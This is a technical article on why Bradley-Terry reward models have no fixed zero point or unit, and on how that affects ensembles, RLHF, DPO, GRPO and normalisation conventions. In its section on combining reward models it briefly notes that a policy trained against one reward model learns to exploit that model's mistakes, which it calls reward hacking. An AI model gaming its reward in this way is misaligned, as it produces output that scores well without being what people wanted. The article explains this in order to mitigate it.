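# Putting separately trained reward models on a common scale

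## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what it cannot learn

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response y to a prompt x with a number r(x, y), which should track how good people would find the response. Language model developers need these scores because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and human raters are too slow to judge the very large number of responses that training produces. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

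Comparisons show how far apart two responses are but not how good either one is, so the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. A developer who trains several reward models and averages their scores, or takes the lowest, may be mixing numbers from different scales. These scales can differ in zero point and unit size, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but a reward model's zero point can also move from one prompt to the next.

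### From choices to scores

The usual training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired contests. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it again in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace its later spread through sports, psychometrics, voting and machine learning. In reward modelling the contestants are two responses to one prompt, and the chance that an annotator prefers the first is

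P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To build the scorer, a developer usually takes an existing language model and swaps its output layer for one that produces a single number. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the following loss small, on average, over all pairs in which annotators preferred y⁺ to y⁻:

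loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss is 0.13 when the preferred response scores 2 points above the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points below. The whole procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

Reward modelling has far fewer comparisons per item than the contests for which statisticians developed the Bradley-Terry formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts it with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. There, 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 votes. One comparison is too few to estimate a response's score separately, so the network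 has to infer the score from features that the text shares with other responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a network can learn the preference probabilities this way as the data grow.

### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of answers the user sees without changing the language model's weights. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper bound on the KL divergence for this shift of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

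Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the weights. The language model under training, which the field calls the policy and writes π, learns to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, π₀ is the model before this stage of training, and λ sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text on which it learned. Developers have typically optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO a second network predicts the reward that the policy can expect; the algorithm makes a response more likely if it does better than the prediction and less likely if it does worse, and a cap limits how much any single update can change.

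Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second network. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, and the algorithm converts their scores r₁, …, r_G into

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Responses with positive Aᵢ become more likely and the rest less likely, usually under a KL penalty as before.

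### The missing zero point

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. The definition sets aside the ordinary uncertainty of small samples: where identification fails, hiring more annotators to do the same job does not help. For the level of a reward model's scores it does fail, and the proof takes two lines. Let C(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and put r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x). Then, for any two responses to x,

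r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + C(x) − r(x, y₂) − C(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so r and r′ give every comparison the same probability and every dataset the same loss.

The votes do not determine the offset, C(x). A model that scores two answers at 4 and 2 fits the votes exactly as well as one that scores them at −1 and −3, because the difference is 2 in both cases. Annotators can produce the same pattern of votes for two excellent proofs as for two worthless ones if each pair differs slightly in clarity, so we cannot tell from the votes which pair was excellent.

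A trained network still has a definite offset for each prompt. The loss does not constrain this offset, so it is a by-product of the starting weights, the architecture and any regularisation the developer applied. Whether it carries information about the prompt is an empirical question that the proof does not settle.

This ambiguity can be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general criterion that ambiguity is harmless for an application if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same result. Using one reward model to choose the best of several answers to one prompt meets this criterion, because the offset shifts all the answers' scores by the same amount.

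### Counting the free constants

A graph of the comparisons shows how much they leave undetermined. Each node is one response to one prompt, so the same sentence in reply to two different prompts counts as two nodes. An edge joins two nodes if annotators compared them. With enough votes, each edge determines the difference between the scores at its ends. Adding these differences along a path gives the score difference between any two nodes in the same connected piece of the graph. Within each piece, the scores are then determined except for a constant that can be added to all of them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states formally that if any set of scores on a connected graph reproduces the choice probabilities, it is unique up to one additive constant.

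No path connects two separate pieces of the comparison graph, so the data don't determine how high the scores in one piece are relative to those in the other. Fang and colleagues therefore define identifiability relative to the comparison graph. If the graph is connected, one convention, such as making all scores sum to zero, fixes every score, while a graph in m pieces needs m conventions, one for each piece.

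*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses an electrical analogy that covers both connected and disconnected comparison graphs. Scores correspond to voltages and comparisons to wires. The current in a wire depends only on the voltage difference between its ends, so adding ten volts everywhere changes no current. The same property appears in the graph's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons at a node, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two nodes. If the graph is connected, the Laplacian sends a vector of scores to zero only if all the scores are equal. If the graph is in pieces, the scores need only be equal within each piece, which gives one free constant per piece.

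The analogy also shows that a graph can be more or less well connected. Han and colleagues bound the error in the estimated difference between two objects by a term that grows with the effective resistance between them, plus a remainder that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. If a single comparison joins two large clusters, their relative level is identified in principle, but the estimate will be poor. Ten comparisons of the same pair have a tenth of the resistance of one.

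Preference datasets for language models are an unfavourable case. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so no edge joins responses to different prompts, and the graph has at least one piece per prompt. A prompt can have more than one piece, for example if annotators compare four responses to it as two separate pairs. MultiPref, a dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used, contains 10,461 pairs of responses over 5,323 prompts, so a reward model fitted to all of it has at least 5,323 free constants.

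Each additional reward model adds its own free constants, at least one per prompt, even if it learns from the same votes, because each model is fitted separately. K models on N prompts therefore have at least K × N free constants, or at least 26,615 for five models on the MultiPref prompts. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) has a smaller version of this problem. It fits a separate Bradley-Terry rating scale for each evaluator and set of contestants. Each scale has just one free constant, which is set by placing a reference contestant at zero. The paper warns that ratings from different scales cannot simply be subtracted from one another.

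The number of undetermined constants depends on which comparisons annotators make. Skalse and colleagues study agents that act over many steps, and allow annotators to compare whole courses of action that begin in different states. Their theorem on noisy comparisons of this sort implies that the total reward of every reachable course of action is determined up to one constant shared by all of them. The equivalent for a language model would be comparing responses to different prompts, which annotators rarely do.

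### The unit

The size of a point on the scale is also hard to determine, because a single choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, which doesn't show which preference is stronger. If annotators never erred, any number of such choices could reveal at most an order. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons therefore contain more information than perfect ones. When annotators err more often on close pairs than on distant ones, in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the frequency of error measures the distance between the options.

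The ruler's length then depends on the annotators. Suppose that each response has a true quality q(x, y), and that an annotator perceives this quality plus a random error. Sun and colleagues show that if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale s, the chance of preferring y₁ is

σ((q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)) / s).

The reward model's formula has no s in it. Training can match these probabilities only by absorbing the noise into the scores, so that

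r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = (q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)) / s.

A true quality gap of 1 appears as a reward gap of 1/s. Careful annotators, with s = 0.5, prefer the better response 88% of the time, and the model learns a gap of 2. Careless annotators, with s = 2, prefer it 62% of the time, and the model learns a gap of 0.5. Both models are correct about their own annotators, but one reward point in the second model represents four times as large a difference in quality as one point in the first.

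So the votes determine the reward gap, unlike the offset, but not how much quality that gap represents. Modelling the annotators explicitly does not remove this ambiguity. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each annotator a reliability β, which ranges from 1 for a sound judge, through 0 for someone who clicks at random, to −1 for someone who reverses every judgement. The likelihood depends only on β multiplied by the reward gap, so multiplying all the rewards by some number and dividing all the reliabilities by the same number leaves the fit unchanged. Such a model can identify which annotators are noisier than others, but the overall scale must still be set by convention.

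The causes of the noise vary from one dataset to another. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats the corresponding parameter as the annotator's commitment to the task, which a good payment scheme should raise. Xing ties it to attention, since annotators easily notice fluency and length but miss errors that take work to find. A vote near 50–50 may then mean that two responses are equally good, or that the difference between them is large but hard to see. It is less clear how much the unit varies in practice. In one dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that the steepness of the curve from true difference to choice varied sixfold between evaluators. They were not grading answers from language models, so the figure is at best a hint about the size of the effect.

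The rule "divide by s" also assumes one noise level for the whole dataset. If annotators' attention differs from pair to pair, no single conversion factor exists, and Xing shows that the fitted model can even rank items in the wrong order, which rescaling cannot fix. In a three-item example, A is better than B and the majority was right in every pair, but the model ranks B above A because annotators saw B's advantage over C much more clearly than A's advantage over C.

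### Why developers combine reward models

Many of these ambiguities go unnoticed when a developer uses a single reward model. They matter more when the developer combines several, and there are two common reasons to do so.

One reason to combine reward models is to reduce the errors of individual models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and model size that differed only in their random seeds. On two tasks with preference data, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out comparisons was less than one percentage point at each size. Yet two models pretrained with different seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. A policy trained against one of these models learns to exploit that model's particular mistakes, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble combines the scores of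 several reward models into one, which can reduce the effect of a mistake that only one of them makes. The usual rules for combining scores are the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement.

The other reason is to combine separate goals. A developer may want answers that are helpful and harmless, and may collect different comparisons for each goal, with different instructions and perhaps different annotators. The sum or the minimum of the two scores is supposed to express a trade-off between the goals.

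Members of an ensemble trained on the same votes share their annotators' noise, so their units should be roughly alike, though their offsets can still differ. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model can differ in both. With the earlier pair of noise levels, suppose y₁ is better by one unit of quality by the first model's standard, and y₂ is better by one unit by the second's. The reward gaps are +2 and −0.5, which average +0.75, so y₁ wins what should have been a tie. The offsets cancel in this calculation, but not under every rule. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the median and the minimum become meaningless if the models have different C(x). The lowest score may come from whichever model has the lowest zero point for that prompt, however highly that model ranks the response.

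## The case for ignoring the offset, and where it fails

The simplest response to the missing zero point is to ignore it. When a developer uses one reward model to compare answers to the same prompt, or to train a policy on them, the offset cancels exactly, however large it is and however much it varies between prompts, so correcting it has no effect. The same is true for a weighted mean of several models. The offset does matter when the developer takes a median or minimum across models, penalises disagreement between them, applies a threshold, or compares answers to different prompts.

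### Why the zero point does not affect the best policy

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) [r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Adding C(x) to every score raises J(π) by C(x) · Σ π(y|x), which is just C(x), because probabilities sum to 1. Every policy gains the same amount, so no policy overtakes another. This remains true when one network of limited capacity has to serve all prompts at once, since the average gain over prompts is the same for every setting of its weights.

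The best policy also has an explicit formula. Define

Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) and π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the normaliser, the number that makes the probabilities in π* sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x).

If we substitute this for r in the objective, π₀ cancels, and what remains is

J(π) = λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

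The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewrites the objective in the same way. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimum. Adding C(x) to every score multiplies both the numerator of π* and every term of Z(x) by exp(C(x)/λ), so the factor cancels.

In the earlier example, one model scores two answers at 4 and 2, and another scores them at −1 and −3. If π₀ gives both answers equal probability and λ = 1, the optimal policy picks the first answer 88% of the time under either model.

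Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this cancellation into a training method. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. A developer therefore needs to find only the right class of functions, and any member of it will do. Their method, DPO, picks the member for which Z(x) = 1, so that the reward is simply λ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

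loss = −log σ(λ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − λ log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))),

which trains the policy on the votes directly, without a separate reward model. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 acted as the judge and chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. The experiment was not designed to isolate the offset, and the models had at most 6 billion parameters. Still, a method with no free offset performed at least as well as the usual pipeline, which has one for every prompt.

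The offset also makes no difference in the other single-model uses, best-of-n selection and GRPO. In GRPO it shifts each reward and the group's mean by C(x) and doesn't change the standard deviation, so every advantage Aᵢ stays the same. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the GRPO advantage as entirely a comparison between a response and its peers on the same prompt.

The strongest point in favour of ignoring the offset is that the argument extends to ensembles, provided that the developer averages. With weights w₁, …, w_K and a separate offset for each model,

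Σ wₖ (rₖ(x, y) + Cₖ(x)) = Σ wₖ rₖ(x, y) + Σ wₖ Cₖ(x).

The last sum again depends only on the prompt, so the K unknown offsets merge into one, which cancels in all the ways just described. The weights may change from prompt to prompt, as long as they are the same for all responses to a given prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) treats a weighted sum of raw scores as the baseline approach to combining goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Differences in the models' units, unlike the offsets, still distort the sum.

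### The cost in noisy gradients

A large offset can nevertheless make the optimum harder to reach. Policy-gradient algorithms, the family to which PPO and GRPO belong, sample a response and move the policy's weights in the direction that makes this response more likely, written ∇ log π(y|x), by an amount proportional to its reward. On average the offset contributes nothing to this movement:

C(x) · Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = C(x) · Σ ∇π(y|x) = C(x) · ∇1 = 0.

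*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) relies on the same identity. The identity applies to the average over all responses, but training uses only a few of them.

The offset can add a lot of noise to gradient estimates, even for a policy with a single weight θ, the log-odds of answering A rather than B. When the two answers are equally likely, the derivative of log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, a sampled response gives a gradient estimate of either 1 or 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Adding 10 to both scores changes the estimates to 6 and −5. The mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is now 5.5, so the developer needs 121 times as many samples for the same precision.

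The remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward before computing the gradient. In the example, a baseline of 1 for the original scores, or 11 for the shifted ones, makes both estimates 0.5 and removes the noise. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the baseline may be random and may depend on the prompt. The average gradient stays the same as long as, given the prompt, the baseline is independent of the response whose reward it is subtracted from.

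A baseline that averages past rewards removes only the part of the offset C(x) that many prompts share. Responses to the same prompt all have the same C(x) in their scores, so subtracting the average score of the other responses removes all of it. RLOO uses this leave-one-out baseline, which *Back to Basics* (2024) found much more effective than a moving average. The baseline excludes the response's own score and so stays independent of that response, which *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) also requires for an unbiased estimate. Using the mean of the whole group breaks that independence, but this only multiplies the gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. For a group of eight the factor is 7/8, which developers can absorb into the learning rate.

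PPO's value network also subtracts the offset, but it has to learn it first. Rafailov and colleagues note that such a network can be difficult to optimise, and that without any normalising term the gradient could have high variance and make learning unstable. Handling the offset therefore requires a baseline for each prompt, which RLOO, GRPO and PPO already include, but not a common scale between reward models.

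### Rules that the offset can overturn

Up to an added constant, weighted sums such as the weighted mean are the only continuous rules for combining scores that preserve the gap between any two responses when each model's scores are shifted by its own constant. To see why, suppose a rule f with this property turns the scores r = (r₁, …, r_K) into one number, and let c be the vector of shifts. Then f(r + c) − f(r) is the same for every r, so it equals its value at r = 0, which is f(c) − f(0). This makes f(r) − f(0) additive, and the only continuous additive functions are weighted sums. Under any other continuous rule, including the median and the minimum, some gaps depend on the offsets.

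Developers have reason to want those other rules because the mean is not conservative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that if one member greatly overrates a response, the mean rises with it, and the policy can exploit the error. The paper tests two alternatives, taking the minimum score and subtracting a multiple of the variance between members from their mean. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports that several recent methods use the variance penalty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum, and reduces the computation required by giving all members one shared network with a separate linear output layer for each. The members can still have different offsets, since each output layer can settle at its own level on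 each prompt.

Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores is meant to protect the policy as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward, but this guarantee is meaningless until we fix the zero points. Comparisons determine the true reward only up to an additive constant, so without fixed zero points we cannot say whether a score of 3 is an overestimate.

For example, three models score responses A and B to one prompt as (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (1.5, 0), so the first and third rank A higher and the second ranks B higher. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores and subtracting 10 from both of the third's gives (12, 10), (−1, 1) and (−8.5, −10). Each model's gap between A and B is unchanged, so each fits its votes exactly as well as before.

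| Rule | Original scores of A and B | Ranked first | Shifted scores of A and B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.83 and 0.33 | A | 0.83 and 0.33 | A |
| Median | 1.5 and 0 | A | −1 and 1 | B |
| Minimum | −1 and 0 | B | −8.5 and −10 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.48 and −0.14 | B | −7.64 and −7.85 | A |

The mean ranks A first by 0.5 in both cases, but the other three verdicts reverse. The original scores also contain arbitrary offsets, and the votes are no reason to prefer those scores, or the verdicts based on them, to the shifted ones.

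The reversals follow from the spacing of the offsets. When the gaps between offsets are wider than the differences between the models' unshifted scores, the three models' scores fall in the same order on every response to the prompt. The minimum is then always the third model's score, and the median is always the second's. The developer has trained three models but is using only one, which brings back the risk of reward hacking that the ensemble was meant to reduce. Because offsets vary between prompts, the model being used can vary too.

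When the offsets are widely spaced, the mean minus the standard deviation is approximately a constant plus a weighted sum of the original scores. Model k has the weight (1 − zₖ)/K, where zₖ is the number of standard deviations by which its offset exceeds the average offset. In the example, the weights are −0.07, 0.33 and 0.74. The first model, which has the highest offset, gets a negative weight, so a response's combined score falls when that model scores it higher.

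The distortion from a variance penalty has no such limit, because it grows in proportion to the offsets. If the developer subtracts 0.2 times the variance, A leads by 0.20 on the original scores and trails by 0.47 on the shifted ones. Doubling the offsets to +20 and −20 makes A trail by 1.13.

Ignoring the offset can be defended even here, because offsets can reverse a ranking by median or minimum only when the models disagree. If every model ranks A above B, so do the median and the minimum, because raising every score raises both. (The same is not true of a rule that penalises disagreement.) But Eisenstein and colleagues found that models often disagree, and these are the cases for which developers build ensembles.

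### Relative and absolute offsets

How much the developer has to fix depends on the rule for combining scores. For the minimum, the median and the penalties for disagreement, only the models' relative offsets matter, which are the differences Cⱼ(x) − Cₖ(x) between models on the same prompt. If all the models share one offset, the minimum, median and mean rise by exactly that amount, and the standard deviation stays the same. The combined score's offset then cancels as a single model's would. K models have K − 1 relative offsets per prompt, so five models on the MultiPref prompts need at least 21,292 constants fixed, rather than 26,615. Eisenstein and colleagues try to bring the models into line during training, with a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

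The offset C(x) matters when raw scores go through any non-linear transform, as Wang and colleagues warn. They propose log σ, which makes further gains count for little once a response is good enough. Take the two answers from before, again with λ = 1 and equal starting chances. If the raw scores are 4 and 2, the transformed scores differ by 0.11, and the optimal policy picks the first answer 53% of the time. If both raw scores drop by 5 points, to −1 and −3, the transformed scores differ by 1.74, and the policy picks the first answer 85% of the time. This happens even with a single reward model, so aligning several models with one another doesn't help if they all score 5 points too high. The transform requires an absolute offset for every model on every prompt, which Wang and colleagues supply by subtracting the score of a reference response.

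Thresholds have the same problem. A filter that accepts every answer with a score above 0 accepts both answers if they score 4 and 2, but rejects both if they score −1 and −3.

Pooled selection, where a developer keeps the highest-scoring answers from a pool that spans many prompts, depends on how the offset differs between prompts. Suppose one prompt's answers score 4 and 2 and another's score 3 and 1. Keeping the best half of the pool selects one answer from each prompt. If the first prompt's offset falls by 5, its answers score −1 and −3, and both selected answers come from the second prompt. Adding the same constant to all four scores would not change which answers are selected, so pooled selection does not need the absolute level. The same is true of a threshold set to pass a given share of the pool, such as the top 30%.

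Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, list which uses of a single scorer survive such a shift. They also show that it can change only how many responses each prompt contributes to the selection, and never the order within a prompt. Whether the offsets that trained models happen to have are good enough for pooled selection is an empirical question, which their selection experiments address. With ensembles and training methods added, their list becomes:

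| Operation | Effect of arbitrary offsets | What the developer must fix |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison or best-of-n with one model | None | Nothing |
| KL-penalised training with one model | Same optimum, but noisier gradients without a baseline | Nothing |
| Group-relative advantages | None | Nothing |
| Direct preference optimisation | None | Nothing |
| Weighted mean of models in any of the uses above | Same as for one model | Nothing |
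| Comparing two policies' average scores on the same prompts | Both averages move equally | Nothing |
| Median or minimum of several models | Can reverse a choice when the models disagree | Relative offsets between models, for each prompt |
| Mean minus standard deviation or variance | Can reverse a choice | Relative offsets between models, for each prompt |
| Non-linear transform before KL-penalised training | Changes the optimal policy | Every model's absolute offset, for each prompt |
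| Keeping the top fraction of a pool across prompts | Changes how many responses each prompt contributes | Differences in offset between prompts |
| Accepting responses above a fixed threshold | Changes which responses pass | The absolute offset, for each prompt |

When the members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, their relative offsets should be set so that their levels agree on each prompt, wherever the common level lies. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model estimate different things, so their offsets have no such natural target. The minimum of their scores depends on how unhelpful an answer must be to count as badly as a given degree of harm. Neither model's training votes contain that judgement, so the developer has to make it, and does so implicitly whenever they choose zero points.

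## Fixing the zero point by convention

Because the votes don't determine the zero point, a developer can choose one. Surveyors do the same when they measure mountains from an agreed sea level. Their figures would be just as comparable with another level, as long as everyone used it. Likewise, the models in an ensemble can use any zero they all share, but they need one for every prompt. The usual conventions fall short because they set either just one zero for the whole model or one per prompt at a point that depends on the training data.

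### One shift for the whole model

The practice began outside language modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted several reward predictors, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, then normalised each predictor separately and averaged the results. They also gave the rewards a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, noting that the comparisons do not determine the rewards' zero point.

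One shift per predictor was about right in that setting, because the clips generally began in different states, which leaves essentially one free constant. The shift was not needed for averaging, since offsets cancel in a mean. Dividing by the standard deviation was the useful step, because it kept a predictor with a small unit, and therefore large numbers, from dominating the average.

Researchers at OpenAI then extended this practice to language models, where every prompt has its own offset. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over responses written by the initial language model, to keep the scale consistent during training. In their online experiments, they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, each time with a new random output layer.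 Without normalisation, each retrained model could have had a different zero, which would have disrupted PPO's value network, and a different unit, which would have changed the effective weight of the KL penalty. Normalisation was therefore a way to put 20 successive reward models on one scale.

Later projects used human-written text as the reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their reward model so that the Reddit posters' own summaries had a mean score of 0. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, added a single bias to its reward model before reinforcement learning so that contractors' demonstration answers had a mean score of 0.

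Two developers who both "set the mean to zero" may choose different zero points if they average over different summaries. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, people preferred one supervised model's summaries to the human references 43% of the time. If the quality gap were the same on every post, the Bradley-Terry formula would put that model's summaries 0.28 points below the references. Moving the zero from the references to the model's summaries would then raise every score by 0.28. This does no harm if every reward model is shifted, but shifting only one makes its scores 0.28 too high relative to the others.

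The zero can also move during training. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a version that subtracts the mean reward of each batch of responses sampled from the current policy, then divides by the batch's standard deviation. This is meant to steady the gradients, but the batch mean rises as the policy improves, so the same response can score above zero early in training and below zero later.

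None of these shifts can remove an offset that varies by prompt. Subtracting a number m from all of a model's scores replaces C(x) with C(x) − m, so the difference between any two prompts' offsets stays the same. In the earlier three-model example, offsets of +10 and −10 reversed three of the four verdicts. If those offsets occur on only one prompt in a thousand and are zero elsewhere, they change the models' averages by just 0.01, and correcting the averages leaves the verdicts on that prompt reversed. For five models on the MultiPref prompts, five global shifts fix only five of at least 26,615 free constants.

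Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work as making the expected reward zero "for all x", which would take a separate shift for each prompt. The OpenAI papers, however, describe one shift for the whole model. A single shift is enough only if trained models' offsets vary little from prompt to prompt, and the convention does not reduce that variation.

### A penalty on the sum of each pair

Eisenstein and colleagues set a zero for each prompt while the reward model is learning. Written as a loss, their objective for one pair is

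−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where η is a small positive number. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would push the sums away from zero, but the text makes the intention clear.) Let d be the gap between the two scores and m their midpoint. The loss is then

−log σ(d) + 4ηm².

The votes affect only the gap d and the penalty affects only the midpoint m, so for a single pair the penalty moves the midpoint to zero. Scores of 4 and 2, of −1 and −3, and of 1 and −1 all give the same Bradley-Terry loss of 0.13. With η = 0.01, the value that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the penalties are 0.36, 0.16 and 0, so training favours 1 and −1.

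The penalty sets the midpoint of each pair to zero by convention, not by measuring quality. In the earlier example, one pair of proofs is excellent and the other is worthless, and the proofs within each pair differ slightly in clarity. The less clear of the excellent proofs gets a negative score, and the clearer of the worthless ones gets a positive score. A developer who pooled the four proofs and kept those scoring above zero would keep one excellent proof and one worthless one.

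The penalty also distorts the gaps between scores when a response appears in more than one pair. Suppose three responses deserve scores of 2, 0 and −2, and annotators compare every pair. The pairs' midpoints are 1, 0 and −1, and no shift can bring all three to zero. The two scores in every pair sum to zero only if all three scores are zero, so the penalty pulls the scores together. With unlimited votes and η = 0.01, the scores that minimise the loss are about 1.78, 0 and −1.78, which makes every gap 11% too small. With η = 0.1, they are about 1.09, 0 and −1.09.

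For n responses compared in every pairing, the average penalty per pair is

η [4r̄² + 2(n − 2)/(n − 1) · V],

where r̄ is the mean of the n scores and V is their variance. The first term sets the zero and does not affect the gaps. The second is absent for n = 2, but for larger n it shrinks the gaps, and its coefficient rises from 1 at n = 3 towards 2. This matters for data like that behind InstructGPT. Its labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses per prompt, and each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. A reward model that learns from such rankings under the penalty gets a different unit from one that learns from isolated pairs, even if the annotators are equally careful.

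Models trained on different pairs also get different zeros. Suppose three answers to one prompt have true qualities of 3, 1 and −1. One model is trained on a comparison of the best two, so its zero is at a quality of 2. Another is trained on a comparison of the worst two, so its zero is at a quality of 0. The middle answer scores −1 on the first model and +1 on the second, although both models follow the same convention and neither is in error. If both generalise correctly to the answer they weren't trained on, the first model gives all three answers lower scores than the second does, so the minimum of the two scores always comes from the first model.

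Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this problem on their training prompts because their models differ only in random seeds and see the same pairs. An ensemble trained on resamples, like that of Christiano and colleagues, would still have it, because a random resample of the same size as the original dataset misses about 37% of the comparisons, leaving each member without a midpoint for many prompts. On new prompts no member has a midpoint, and the penalty helps only to the extent that the networks have learned to place zero similarly on unfamiliar text. Ensembles did better than single models in the published results, but all the preference-trained models in the comparison used η = 0.01, so the results do not show how well the penalty works on new prompts.

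### Centring a whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a looser constraint, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. It adds to the loss λ times the square of the mean score of all responses in a training batch. (Here λ is the weight of this penalty, not the price of KL divergence.)

Hong and colleagues wanted to make a single reward model more reliable on unfamiliar text, rather than to align several models. A reward model's last layer computes the score by taking the dot product of a weight vector and a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt and response. They found that the length of the weight vector stays close to 1 during training, so the Bradley-Terry loss widens the gaps between scores largely by increasing the differences between hidden states. They argue that the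 resulting spread in the lengths of hidden states makes the model overconfident, and that penalising extreme scores limits that spread.

As a way of setting zeros, this penalty is close to a global shift. A high midpoint on one prompt can balance a low one on another, because only the batch mean has to be zero. If each batch is a random draw of b pairs, the expected penalty is

λ (μ² + V/b),

where μ is the mean of the pairs' midpoints and V is now the variance of those midpoints. With b = 1 this is exactly Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty with η = λ/4. Hong and colleagues used 128 pairs per batch and, in most experiments, λ = 0.001. The pull on differences between midpoints is then about 5,000 times weaker than in Eisenstein and colleagues' setting.

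The gradient Hong and colleagues give does not match their formula, which penalizes the square of the mean score. Their gradient is proportional to each response's own score, which would be correct if the penalty were on the mean of the squared scores. A penalty on the squared mean pushes every score in the batch in the same direction by the same amount. Penalizing the squared scores would restrain outliers directly, as the argument about overconfidence requires, but it would also shrink the gaps between scores.

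To test reliability, Hong and colleagues trained reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs of responses, using another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. They measured agreement with ArmoRM's rankings on new prompts answered by language models absent from the training data, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The penalty raised τ for all four base models, but only by 0.001 to 0.024. On familiar prompts and response styles, accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point.

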